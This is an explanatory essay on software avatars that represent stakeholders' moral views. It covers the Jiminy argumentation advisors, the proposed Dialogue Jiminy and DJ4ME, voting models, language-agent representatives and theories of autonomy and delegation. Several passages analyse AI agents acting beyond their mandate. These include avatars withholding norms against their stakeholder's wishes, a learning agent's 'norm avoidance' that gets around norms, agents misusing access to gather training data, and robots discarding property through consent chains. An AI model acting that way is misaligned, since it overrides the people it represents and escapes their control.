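# Autonomy of people represented by software agents in moral decisions

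## What does it mean for software to represent someone in a moral decision?

Some software systems make, or help make, moral decisions that affect several people. Their designers often want the moral views of all those people to count, but nobody can ask them when the decision is made. One solution is to give each person a representative inside the system. This is a program that stores the person's moral views, or a model of them, and uses them when a case comes up.

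Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a family home that has internal cameras and checks its air for hazards such as carbon monoxide. Its sensors detect marijuana in a teenager's room. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the local police. The parents think bad behaviour is their business and that the police should stay out once the parents know about it. Local law prohibits minors from smoking marijuana and calls for alerting the police. The manufacturer wants to treat its customers well, so it would not report them unless the law required it. The house could not avoid the decision by phoning the parents for advice, because that would alert them, which is already one of the three options.

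More often, the obstacle to consulting people is time. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper on the same design, treats it as obvious that the parties cannot be available to advise every copy of a device as it works. A self-driving car may have less than a second to decide. A transplant service choosing which of two patients receives a kidney has longer, but it cannot poll the public about each organ. Many decisions also affect future generations, who cannot be consulted at all.

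A *stakeholder* is a person, group or institution that a decision affects and whose moral views are supposed to count in it. An *avatar* is a software agent that represents one stakeholder's moral views in a decision procedure. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma et al., 2026) uses the word more broadly, for personal agents that look after a user's work, money and appointments over long periods. The *principal* is the person for whom an agent, human or software, acts, and the agent's *mandate* is what the principal has authorised it to do, and within what limits. A *norm* is a rule that specifies what is obligatory, what is permitted, or what counts as what, in given circumstances. "If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police" is a norm of obligation. In the smart home, it applies only in combination with a second norm, that a minor's smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour.

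A person has *autonomy* when they govern their own life by values and reasons they accept as theirs. Engineers also call machines autonomous, but here the word applies only to people. In the smart home, the parents and the teenager have autonomy that a system could respect or override, but the statute book has no autonomy.

### Whose views, measured how, combined how

Liao and colleagues object to the simpler design of building in only the manufacturer's values, or only the law's, because a system that takes its morality from one stakeholder will serve that stakeholder and neglect the others. A device that reported every offence its owner committed would suit the law, for example, but they doubt that anyone would buy it. Leaving everything to the owner works no better, because people want cars to sacrifice one passenger to save several people when they are the pedestrians, but would rather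 not own such a car themselves.

The objection rests on an old principle of procedural justice, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that this principle motivates many such schemes but denies that it relieves designers of moral choices. He argues that society has many possible aggregate ethical views, not a single one for a machine to discover. Which one the system produces depends on three decisions that someone must make before it runs: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot avoid these decisions by choosing to "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure for doing so already contains answers to all three.

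His main illustration is the speed of a self-driving car. Going faster suits the occupants, but going slower saves energy, which benefits nearly everyone else. A car that learns its driving style only from its occupants therefore denies standing to everyone outside it. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers program the vehicle, so this exclusion would matter a good deal across a world fleet. Measurement is difficult even with one person. If an environmentalist habitually drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will go slower, and there is a case for treating either result as her true view. Aggregation is difficult because majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Three people can rank three options so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers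 B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

The smart home raises all three questions, and standing is the easiest to miss. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre treat the family as one stakeholder, with a single set of norms that contains both the parents' rules about bad behaviour and the teenager's rule that smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal behaviour. One avatar therefore represents two parties who may well disagree about the decision. Aggregation also affects the outcome. Liao and colleagues show that, with the same norms and ranking of values, one rule for comparing sets of values selects calling the police, while another leaves calling and not calling tied.

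*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, distinguishes two meanings of "combining". A system may combine moral considerations, such as health and privacy, or it may combine the views of different people. A parent torn between health and privacy needs to combine considerations even when no one else's views are involved. Whoever controls standing, measurement or aggregation can also skew the result. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers an extreme case, in which manipulators change the make-up of society itself, for instance through fertility policy.

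### Three kinds of representative

Baum notes that the views of parties who cannot be present have to be measured by proxy, with someone who is available describing the views the absent party would have. Avatars are software proxies of this kind, and designers have built them from three sorts of material.

The oldest way for software to represent someone is through explicit rules. In the Jiminy systems, moral advisors that look for agreement among stakeholders, each stakeholder supplies norms in advance. In the simplest version, stakeholders fill in a table with situations as rows and possible decisions (alert the authorities, alert the household, no alert) as columns. Anyone can read the result, and other stakeholders can criticise it. Liao and colleagues concede that such a system covers only the situations that stakeholders thought of beforehand, though stakeholders can amend their norms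 later, much as legislators amend a statute when a new danger appears.

A second approach fits a statistical model to a person's choices instead of using stated rules. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,254,285 comparisons between pairs of outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged dilemmas facing a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The method describes each outcome by features such as the number, age and sex of the victims, and gives each person a set of weights on those features. The weights determine an average score μ for each outcome. The model adds random noise to the scores, so the probability that the person prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* is Φ(μ(a) − μ(b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This probability is one half when the scores are equal and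 approaches one as *a*'s score rises above *b*'s. The model can then estimate the person's preferences in dilemmas they never saw.

The method merges the voters' individual models into one summary before the car meets a dilemma, and on the road the car takes the outcome with the highest score in that summary. This matters for anyone who thinks of the models as representatives, because no voter's own model takes part in the decision. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a large family of voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count, would accept the same winner, so the choice among those rules does not affect the outcome. The individual models also rest on little data, since Noothigattu and colleagues suggest asking each voter for a few dozen comparisons and the dataset averages about fourteen per voter.

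Other projects model each person separately. In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), stakeholders in a food-donation service built models of their own views, which then voted on their behalf on how to balance equity against efficiency. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses choices between pairs of kidney patients, from studies with 15 and 40 participants. It fits a separate model to each participant, on the grounds that moral judgments differ too much between people for a single model.

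Language models supply the third kind. Here the representative is an agent that its designers have instructed with, or trained on, what a person has said, and it can put that person's case in sentences. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual members of small British groups that were looking for a common statement on a political question. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, relied on an interview instead: an agent questions a person about a policy and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. (Habermolt is another recent trial of agent representatives.)

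In a preregistered experiment, 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to represent them, or were interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, and it closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The other four discussants were always AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment did not test how participants would feel about sending an agent to a discussion with real people.

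### Predicting, speaking for, deciding for

All three kinds of representative can do any of three jobs, and writers on the subject easily shift from one job to another. A program may predict what a person would say. It may speak for the person by presenting claims or arguments to others in their name. Or it may decide for them, so that its output settles the matter.

Wu and colleagues describe a user who promised weeks ago to attend a parent–teacher meeting and now has a work trip on the same day. On their account, a good personal agent might look for a later departure, and if neither engagement can move, it should bring the conflict back to the user. Suppose the agent has years of her messages and correctly predicts that she would skip the trip. She may find the prediction useful as a reminder, but it doesn't give the agent permission to tell her manager that her child's school comes first,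 since she may want to choose her own words or keep her reasons private. If she lets the agent ask her manager about another date, it still needs her permission to cancel the flight. Each step needs its own permission, even if the prediction is correct, because the message commits her in front of another person and the cancellation removes an option.

Jarrett and colleagues draw a related distinction between a clone and a representative. A clone would produce every possible utterance with the same probability as the original person in every situation. They think this standard is too strict, because much of what people say is style that doesn't affect the result, and also too lenient, because small errors can compound over several rounds of conversation. Under their own test, a program represents someone well if putting it in the person's place leaves the expected value of the final outcome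 unchanged, whatever it says along the way. This seems right as a measure of influence, but it leaves out something people care about when another speaks for them, since a woman may object to an argument made in her name even if it changed nothing. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) moves even further from the clone by likening the AI surrogate to a lawyer, a delegate whom the citizen "employs" for skills the citizen lacks. A lawyer would do this job poorly by only repeating what the client would have said in court.

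But clients appoint their lawyers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes a legal definition in which agency arises when a principal agrees that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that other person consents. Software cannot consent, but the person it represents may or may not have agreed to the arrangement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) separates actual authority, which the principal confers, from ostensible authority, where the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. A mandate corresponds to actual authority. The manager who gets the letter about the trip may have only ostensible authority to go on.

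The Moral Machine shows how quickly a mandate can expand beyond its original purpose. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the website was originally meant to help understand how people make ethical decisions, and that their own work began when they realised the same data could be used to automate such decisions. Visitors had responded to dilemmas as research questions, but the proposed system would use their answers to choose whom a car hits.

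### The device as moral proxy

Even a simple device can represent someone in a moral decision. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Jason Millar (2015) argued that artefacts are not morally neutral and should face moral scrutiny along with the people around them. He calls a device a moral proxy when its design or settings settle a moral question that arises in its use. For example, an implanted defibrillator restarts a failing heart when it is switched on, so switching it off carries out a decision not to resuscitate. If the patient did not choose the setting, the device acts for whoever did, and she is in the same position as a patient whose doctor decides without asking her.

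Millar extends the point to a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has fallen in the road or swerve and kill its passenger, Steve. If engineers fix the answer, the car is their proxy and not Steve's, even if Steve agrees with them. Millar holds that the choice should be Steve's because his life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. That reasoning holds for the defibrillator, where only the patient's life is at stake. It is much weaker for the car, because the child's life is also at risk and the child can't control the car's settings. When a decision affects several people, giving the user control of the device also gives the user control over what happens to the others, which is the reason for wanting an avatar for each person.

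Millar's ideal proxy makes no decisions and only conveys what the person wants. An avatar in the Dialogue Jiminy, a planned successor to the earlier Jiminy advisors, would have more discretion. The University of Luxembourg's *DJ4ME* project (2025–2028) gives it "full control in how to represent its stakeholder". Suppose the parents in the smart home return to find that the house called the police after their avatar argued their side and lost. They could ask how much control they kept after handing over their norms, and what respect for their autonomy required of a system acting in their absence. They could also ask whether the avatar represented them faithfully, whether it was entitled to choose its own strategy, and whether the rules protected them from cleverer avatars on the other side. They might wonder whether they should have done the moral thinking themselves, and they would certainly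 want to know who is responsible for the call to the police.

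## How much control do stakeholders have in the Jiminy systems?

In the Autonomous Jiminy, the moral advisor that Liao and colleagues described in 2023, stakeholders write their own norms. The system builds arguments from these norms, works out which arguments defeat which, and gives the device a recommendation. "Autonomous" means only that the system does this by itself. The stakeholders' control depends on how the system uses their norms, and Liao and colleagues work through one example in enough detail to check this.

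The device is a smart speaker that listens in on a home and stores what it hears. It has picked up information about a coming event that could kill many people. Three stakeholders have norms that apply: the household, the law, and the manufacturer, which is registered in Norway. The speaker has to determine whether to report the threat, whether to protect the household's privacy, and whether to collect data without permission.

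### Norms and arguments

Liao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of norms. Regulative norms impose obligations, constitutive norms define what counts as what, and permissive norms make exceptions. For example, a professional who must keep clients' secrets may have permission to reveal them when a client is a danger to themselves or others. Constitutive norms impose no duties, but they can still decide a case. Two stakeholders who disagree about whether a recorded conversation counts as blasphemy may reach opposite conclusions about calling the police without disagreeing about any duty.

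The smart-speaker example has six norms. The GDPR in the table is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data.

| Stakeholder | Kind of norm | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | regulative | the speaker collects user data | protect users' privacy |
| Household | regulative | the speaker finds a grave threat | report it to the authorities |
| Law | regulative | the manufacturer made the speaker | comply with the law |
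| Law | regulative | the manufacturer does business legally in Norway | comply with the GDPR |
| Manufacturer | regulative | the speaker finds a grave threat | collect data without users' permission |
| Manufacturer | constitutive | the manufacturer has registered in Norway | this counts as doing business legally there |

An argument starts from the facts of the case and applies norms to reach a conclusion. For example, the speaker collects user data, and devices that collect user data should protect privacy, so the speaker should protect privacy. Constitutive norms can supply intermediate steps, but obligations cannot. Liao and colleagues rule out arguments that treat what ought to happen as if it had happened, so a company's duty to register in Norway would not by itself support the conclusion that it does business there.

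Arguments clash when their conclusions do, and all stakeholders share a single list of which conclusions clash. Some clashes apply in only one direction. Protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, but neither holds in reverse. Three pairs clash in both directions: privacy and compliance with the law, privacy and data collection, and data collection and the GDPR.

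One argument defeats another if it attacks it and ranks at least as high. Facts outrank both obligations and conclusions about what counts as what. Those conclusions outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations, because permissions are exceptions. Two obligations start out with equal rank, so if they attack each other, each defeats the other. When a lower-ranked argument attacks a higher-ranked one, the higher-ranked one defeats it, even if the list includes no attack in that direction.

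An extension is a set of arguments that someone could accept together. No member defeats another, and whenever an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that argument. For the smart speaker, Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions, which cannot be enlarged without breaking one of these conditions. A case may have several, each a coherent position on what to do. If obligations in different extensions clash, there is a moral dilemma, and the system moves up a level to try to resolve it. It can stop at the first level without a dilemma, where it recommends every obligation that appears in at least one extension.

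When the stakeholders' norms agree, the system has no conflict to resolve. For example, if a sensor in a hospital detects smoke and every stakeholder's norms call for the fire alarm, the system recommends the alarm at once.

### The smart speaker at four levels

At level one, the system considers each stakeholder separately, and each has exactly one extension. The household's extension contains its argument for privacy, which defeats its argument for reporting. The law's extension contains the argument for complying with the law. Its GDPR norm has no effect, because that norm applies to companies that do business legally in Norway and none of the law's own norms determines which companies do. The manufacturer's extension contains the argument for collecting data without permission and the conclusion that the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. Every pair of stakeholders is in conflict.

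Level two pools the arguments, though each argument still uses only one stakeholder's norms. Arguments can now defeat those of other stakeholders, and there are two extensions. One obliges the speaker to collect data without permission and to report the threat. The other obliges it to protect privacy. Neither includes the argument for complying with the law, because the manufacturer's argument for collecting data defeats it, and the only argument that defeats the manufacturer's is the household's privacy argument, which also defeats the legal one. The household's argument for reporting the threat can now be accepted in the first extension, because the data collection argument defeats the privacy argument that had blocked it.

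At level three the system pools the norms themselves, so one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders. This yields one new argument: the manufacturer has registered in Norway, its own norm counts that as doing business legally there, and the law's norm requires companies that do so to comply with the GDPR, so the manufacturer must comply. This argument and the argument for data collection defeat each other. There are now three extensions: comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat; collect data and report the threat; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy. As Liao and colleagues remark, pooling has made matters worse, since the two clashes between obligations at level two have become five.

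It can also help. In a variant of the example, the law has no GDPR norm but permits companies that do business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy. The law cannot use this permission at level two, for the same reason it could not use the GDPR norm. Once the system adds the manufacturer's norm about business in Norway, the permission applies and defeats both the household's argument for privacy and the manufacturer's argument for collecting data. One extension is left, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

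In the original example the system has to go on to level four, where it adds three norms of its own that rank the stakeholders according to circumstances. If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If the device has found a threat, the law outranks the household, and if there is no threat, the household outranks the law. Here the law outranks both. The household's argument for privacy therefore no longer defeats the law's argument, which now defeats the manufacturer's argument for data collection instead of being defeated by it. Only one of the three extensions remains, so the final recommendation is to comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

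### What became of the norms

Liao and colleagues use the example to show how the system reaches a single answer. We can also use it to trace what happens to each stakeholder's norms after the stakeholder gives up control of them.

On its own, the household's system accepts privacy and rejects reporting. The final recommendation does the opposite, but it relies on the household's own norm in favour of reporting threats. Neither the law nor the manufacturer has such a norm. The law's argument removes the household's objection to reporting, so the speaker goes to the authorities. If the household had left that norm out, there would have been no argument for reporting, and the recommendation would have been only to comply with the law and the GDPR.

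The household did write that devices should report grave threats, but it never said which of its two norms should give way to the other. Privacy takes precedence at level one because the shared list of conflicts counts privacy against reporting and not the other way round. Liao and colleagues show that the household's norms alone allow two equally good ways to keep as many norms as possible, one with privacy and one with reporting. So the household chose neither the original order of its norms nor the reversal. The framework allows a stakeholder to rank its own obligations, but Liao and colleagues leave such rankings aside.

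The manufacturer's position is stranger, because its own norm contributed to an argument against its data collection. The law's GDPR norm did not apply until the manufacturer's norm about doing business in Norway triggered it. When the system uses a ranking of stakeholders to compare their arguments at level four, it ignores any stakeholder who contributed to both sides. The GDPR argument draws on the law and the manufacturer, and the argument for data collection draws on the manufacturer alone. Removing the manufacturer leaves the law on one side and nobody on the other, so the GDPR argument wins under the definition of this comparison. Taken literally, the definition gives the same result even if the system ranks the manufacturer above the law.

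Even if the manufacturer had withheld its norm, the argument for data collection would have failed. When Liao and colleagues work through the example without the GDPR argument, the general argument for complying with the law still defeats the argument for data collection at level four, so the speaker must still comply with the law and report the threat. By contributing the norm, the manufacturer took on an explicit duty under the GDPR.

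The recommendation also depends heavily on a fact that no stakeholder supplied. The example assumes that the speaker has found a threat, although Liao and colleagues acknowledge that whether something legally amounts to a threat is debatable. That fact triggers the household's reporting norm and the manufacturer's norm about data collection, and it also puts the law above the household. If the speaker had established that there was no threat, the same rules would have put the household first, and the recommendation would have been to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. The speaker's reading of an overheard conversation therefore matters more for the household than any of the household's own norms, and in this version of the example the household's avatar cannot dispute that reading.

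Designers also influence the recommendations by choosing what counts as an acceptable set of arguments. Instead of preferred extensions, a designer could use the grounded extension, the smallest set that contains every argument it defends. Liao and colleagues note that it is always unique and efficient to compute, but easily leads to empty recommendations. In the smart speaker example, the only undefeated argument at level two is that the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. The grounded extension contains that conclusion and the plain facts, but no obligations. A single extension without obligations contains no dilemma, so a system that stopped at the first level free of dilemmas would stop there. It would give the speaker no guidance on what to do, even though the stakeholders had supplied the same norms as with preferred extensions.

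Finally, Liao and colleagues take the ranking of the stakeholders as given and say only that its source depends on the field of application. Who should set it is a question about the fairness of the whole procedure. To prevent one abuse of the ranking, the system settles disputes about the description of the situation before it applies any ranking. Suppose a ranking puts the law first in life-threatening situations, and the stakeholders' avatars disagree about whether a situation is life-threatening. If the ranking could be used to settle that dispute, the law's avatar could win it simply by describing the situation as life-threatening.

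Liao and colleagues compare stakeholders to countries in international law, which have no fixed ranking. But they note that each country's own law contains rules for cross-border cases, such as an inheritance that involves two countries, whereas the Jiminy has a single set of rules for choosing between stakeholders. Unlike a country, which has some say over when it gives way to another country's law, a household has no say over when it gives way to the manufacturer.

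### What stakeholders can still do

Stakeholders still have some control, because each is responsible for its own norms and can change them. In an extended abstract of the work, Liao and colleagues give two reasons for not simply resolving every dilemma before the device goes on sale. Stakeholders change over a device's lifetime, and the system lets its operators add or remove them and trace which ones supported each decision. But changing a norm affects every later case. If a household deletes its reporting norm to protect itself from one recommendation, the norm is also gone for threats the household would want the speaker to report.

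Stakeholders could also agree on how far the procedure may go. Liao and colleagues suggest that in sensitive applications they might accept the recommendation of the earliest level at which no dilemma remains. This would avoid ranking stakeholders unless necessary, and might avoid combining one stakeholder's norms with its rivals' judgments. So the designers had noticed that a stakeholder might object to how level three uses its norms. But they generally think higher levels give better recommendations. In the smart-speaker example, stopping early does not help, because the first three levels all end in dilemmas.

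The user may have a cruder form of control. Liao and colleagues consider an "off" switch that disconnects the advisor so that it no longer constrains the device. The household could use such a switch to stop the advisor from applying the law's and the manufacturer's norms, but this would also stop it from applying the household's own.

Finally, stakeholders can get an explanation. The system records which argument defeated which, so it can trace its recommendation back through the defeats. The household would learn that reporting follows from its own norm, that only its own argument for privacy opposed reporting, and that the law's argument defeated the argument for privacy. This explanation is unusually clear and gives the household a reason to rewrite its norms for next time, but it cannot change the decision it explains.

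### Avatars that argue

Two of the system's designers soon acknowledged the problem. In *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning* (2023), Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, who named the Autonomous Jiminy, list as a weakness that "stakeholders have no control over how their norms will be used". To address this, they propose the Dialogue Jiminy, in which avatars would put forward arguments, question those of other avatars, and decide when to concede. In the Autonomous Jiminy, an avatar is little more than a store of norms for the system to use.

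The discussion would be a persuasion dialogue, a formal exchange in which each participant tries to persuade the others. Pardo and colleagues list five speech acts: claim, since, why, concede and retract. The first three allow replies, which either continue the attack or surrender.

| Speech act | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a conclusion | Ask why | Concede the conclusion |
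| Support a conclusion with reasons ("since") | Ask why one of the reasons holds, or give reasons for the opposite conclusion | Concede one of the reasons, or concede the conclusion |
| Ask why | Give reasons | Retract the conclusion |

Pardo and colleagues do not run the smart-speaker example as a dialogue, but it might go as follows. The law's avatar claims that the speaker should comply with the GDPR, and the manufacturer's avatar asks why. The law's avatar replies that the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. The manufacturer's avatar may concede this or ask why again. If it asks again, the law's avatar needs a norm about what counts as doing business in Norway, and only the manufacturer has one. The manufacturer's avatar might force the law's avatar to retract its claim by not disclosing that norm.

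Holding back a norm might not work for the manufacturer's avatar. Every stakeholder's norms are public in the Autonomous Jiminy, and if the Dialogue Jiminy keeps them public, the law's avatar could simply cite the manufacturer's norm. The household's avatar would have an easier time. It could hold back the norm about reporting threats and argue only for privacy, and the other avatars would have little basis for arguing the opposite, since no other stakeholder has a norm in favour of reporting. An avatar could also hold the norm back in one case and use it in another. The Autonomous Jiminy lacks this option, because a household that edits its norms in advance cannot vary them from case to case.

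Losing an argument also means something different in the Dialogue Jiminy. When the Autonomous Jiminy rejects the household's argument for privacy, the household can still believe that the argument was right and that the law merely outranked it. The Dialogue Jiminy would explain its recommendations by reporting that certain avatars had convinced their opponents, who then retracted their attacks. If the household's avatar had retracted the argument for privacy, the household would therefore be on record as having changed its mind, whatever its members thought.

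Pardo and colleagues distinguish persuasion dialogues, which resolve conflicts of opinion, from deliberation dialogues, which decide on a course of action. They prefer persuasion but do not explain why, although a device with a moral dilemma needs a course of action. The choice affects how much strategy matters. An avatar trying to persuade the others has an obvious motive to withhold an awkward norm, and it would have less reason to do so if the participants were looking together for the best thing to do.

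In the same passage, Pardo and colleagues write that the Dialogue Jiminy, unlike its predecessor, will "preserve the stakeholders' autonomy by letting the avatars choose strategies" in the dialogue. They don't define autonomy or argue for the claim, which is a single sentence in a sketch of future research. Later they describe the aim more modestly, as a moral advisor to which stakeholders can "substantially contribute" through their avatars. People can contribute substantially to a decision without having any control over it, as witnesses do in court.

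### The DJ4ME project

The sketch has since become the DJ4ME project, with money from Luxembourg's national research fund. On the project's main page, the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, the researchers promise "full control" for the avatars and a two-way language interface. Stakeholders would use the interface to tell their avatars which norms to claim and how to use them strategically in arguments, and the device would use it to explain its final decision to the stakeholders in ordinary terms.

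The work plan on the University of Luxembourg's *Organization* page has three strands. One will design the language and rules of the dialogue and study the strategies avatars can use. Another will use language models to turn stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules, and finished dialogues into explanations in plain English. The third will build demonstrators of both Jiminy systems and evaluate them in case studies of autonomous cars and food recommenders. The language models will add a stage at which a stakeholder can lose control before any dialogue begins. If the household asks the speaker to report "serious" threats, the formal rule a model produces will determine which threats count as serious, and the avatar will then argue from that rule.

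The project's kick-off meeting, announced for December 2025 on the University of Luxembourg's *Events* page, invited scholars to present their work on norms, persuasion and strategic argument and to discuss future research. In April 2026 the university's *Publications* page for the project listed only one paper, the 2023 paper on the Autonomous Jiminy. The Dialogue Jiminy is so far a proposal, with no published protocol and no experiments on people whom its avatars represent.

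In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from the same university supervised by van der Torre, Alcaraz (2026) combines Jiminy-style advisors with a device that learns by trial and error from rewards. The advisors use arguments to determine whether a norm applies in the circumstances, and the device learns to take their verdicts into account. Writing out every exception to a norm by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that automatically extracts the reasons for and against applying a norm. This would spare stakeholders work, but an avatar built this way could rely on reasons that its stakeholder never gave. Another danger Alcaraz describes is "norm avoidance", in which the learning device gets around norms, for instance by reaching a state in which an exception applies. A stakeholder's norm could then prevail in every argument without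 controlling what the device does.

### The avatar's control and the stakeholder's

An avatar's control over a dialogue differs from its stakeholder's control over the avatar, and more of one can mean less of the other. Consider again the household's avatar that withholds the norm about reporting threats. The avatar has made a choice that the Autonomous Jiminy did not allow, but the household may not have made any choice. It supplied the norm, presumably because it wanted the speaker to report grave threats, and its avatar has now decided that privacy matters more in this case. If the household had told the avatar to put privacy first whenever the two norms conflict, withholding the norm would have carried out the household's decision. Nobody could tell from the dialogue alone which of these had happened, because the avatar makes the same moves in both cases.

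The plans for DJ4ME seem inconsistent about whether stakeholders or their avatars have control. If the avatars have full control, the instructions on strategy that stakeholders give them through the interface are only advice. The University of Luxembourg page does not specify whether the avatars must obey them. Perhaps the researchers mean only that each avatar will be free from interference by the other avatars and the central system. That would answer the complaint that the Autonomous Jiminy decides for itself how to use a stakeholder's norms. It would leave open whether the household can limit what its avatar does, find out which strategy it used, or reverse a concession.

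An avatar's freedom counts as the stakeholder's autonomy only if there is a reason to treat the avatar's choice as the stakeholder's own, for example that the stakeholder authorised it or would have made the same choice. Pardo and colleagues give no such reason, and they do not raise the separate question of whether an avatar's strategic freedom can be justified at all. The work plan also includes no test of whether stakeholders would recognise their avatars' strategies as their own. Furthermore, the claim is about stakeholders in general, but of the three in the smart-speaker example, only the members of the household have any autonomy to preserve.

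## What does respecting a represented person's autonomy require?

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu claim that avatars with a free choice of strategy would preserve stakeholders' autonomy. Testing that claim requires an account of what makes a value or reason a person's own. Philosophers disagree about this, and an avatar that satisfies one account may fail another.

### What makes a value someone's own

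In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it did not move him, while the other is content with it. Both take the drug, but only the first does so against his own will. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as a capacity for this kind of reflection, in which people step back from their desires and either accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order values. On this account, an avatar should represent the motives a person endorses, which may differ from those the person usually acts on. For example, if a mother reads her son's messages every night but is ashamed of it, an avatar that had learned from her behaviour would argue for surveillance and so misrepresent her, even if it could predict her actions exactly.

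John Christman objected that people sometimes endorse a value only because someone has manipulated them. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he therefore looks at how the person came to have the value. Roughly, a desire is the person's own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention, and if nothing (hypnosis, for example) had disabled their capacity to reflect. Suppose a father wholeheartedly endorses having his smart speaker report every offence because its manufacturer has sent him alarming stories about local crime for years. By Christman's test, this desire is not his own if he would have objected had he noticed how the stories were influencing him. To respect autonomy in this sense, a representative needs some record of where a person's stated values came from, and it must not create the values it then represents.

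*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, criticises the picture of the autonomous person as self-sufficient. People learn and continue to govern themselves within relationships, which can support or damage their capacity to do so. Marina Oshana goes further than many relational theorists, holding that a person under someone else's control lacks autonomy even if they are content with the arrangement. If a family has a single avatar and the parents did all the talking when the family wrote its norms, the teenager's agreement is weak evidence of what he thinks. Designers who accept a relational account have to ask who held power when a person stated their views, and they should leave room for people to work out those views with others.

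For Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a will is autonomous when it acts on principles it could also will as laws for everyone, whatever its inclinations. Onora O'Neill, in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), distinguishes this "principled autonomy" from the individual independence that "autonomy" usually means in medical ethics. A father who wants the house to report other people's sons but never his own has a clear preference, and an avatar could represent it faithfully, but he is not exercising autonomy in Kant's sense. Kantians would also forbid a representative to deceive or manipulate its principal, or to deceive other people in the principal's name. Their view allows the least delegation of moral judgement, because a principle that someone else adopts on my behalf is not one I have given myself.

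### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

A person can hand over a decision and still govern himself. Dworkin uses the story of Odysseus to show this. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says later. The crew are carrying out his own plan even while they keep him from moving.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, apply a similar idea to software agents that search, negotiate and buy things online. They argue that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it is only a means for the principal to exercise an existing entitlement. Anyone who obstructs the delegate therefore obstructs the principal. They compare the agent to a patient's surrogate, who acts with the patient's authority in a situation the patient cannot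 manage alone. They conclude that if people may use a website, its owner should normally admit agents those people have authorised.

This argument works well for errands but gives less support to avatars in moral decisions. People cannot delegate more authority than they have, and when a decision affects several stakeholders, none of them is entitled to settle it alone. If the household is entitled to be heard on whether its smart speaker contacts the police, its avatar inherits only that right. The comparison with surrogates is also weaker than it looks, because many surrogates have the role only as next of kin and the patient never authorised them.

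An authorisation counts only if the principal has set its scope and knows what they are agreeing to. Pattison and colleagues defend delegation only within a scope that the user has set. They point out that agency law imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience on agents, and that an agent wrongs the principal when it oversteps its authority. Their example is an agent that uses its access to gather training data for its developer. In the smart-speaker example, the household's own norm about grave threats became the basis for a report that its privacy norm opposed. If the household had not known this could happen, it would not really have authorised its avatar.

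European data protection law, as summarised in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026), requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time. The paper examines what happens to consent when one machine passes a task to another. For example, a resident tells a home hub to keep the house tidy. The hub asks a kitchen robot to clean, and the kitchen robot works with a delivery robot to throw out expired items. Each machine interprets its instruction reasonably, but most people would not think they had agreed to have their property thrown out.

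Haklidir suggests scoring this risk with a weighted sum:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

IR stands for how irreversible the action is, Δt for the time since the person consented, D for the number of handovers and A for how ambiguous the original consent was. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the worked example, a patient has accepted "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse passes the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot give it to the patient. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. Giving the medicine rates 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for the three hours since the patient consented, 0.6 for the handovers and 0.3 for ambiguity. The weighted total is 0.495, which exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the system goes ahead without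 asking again.

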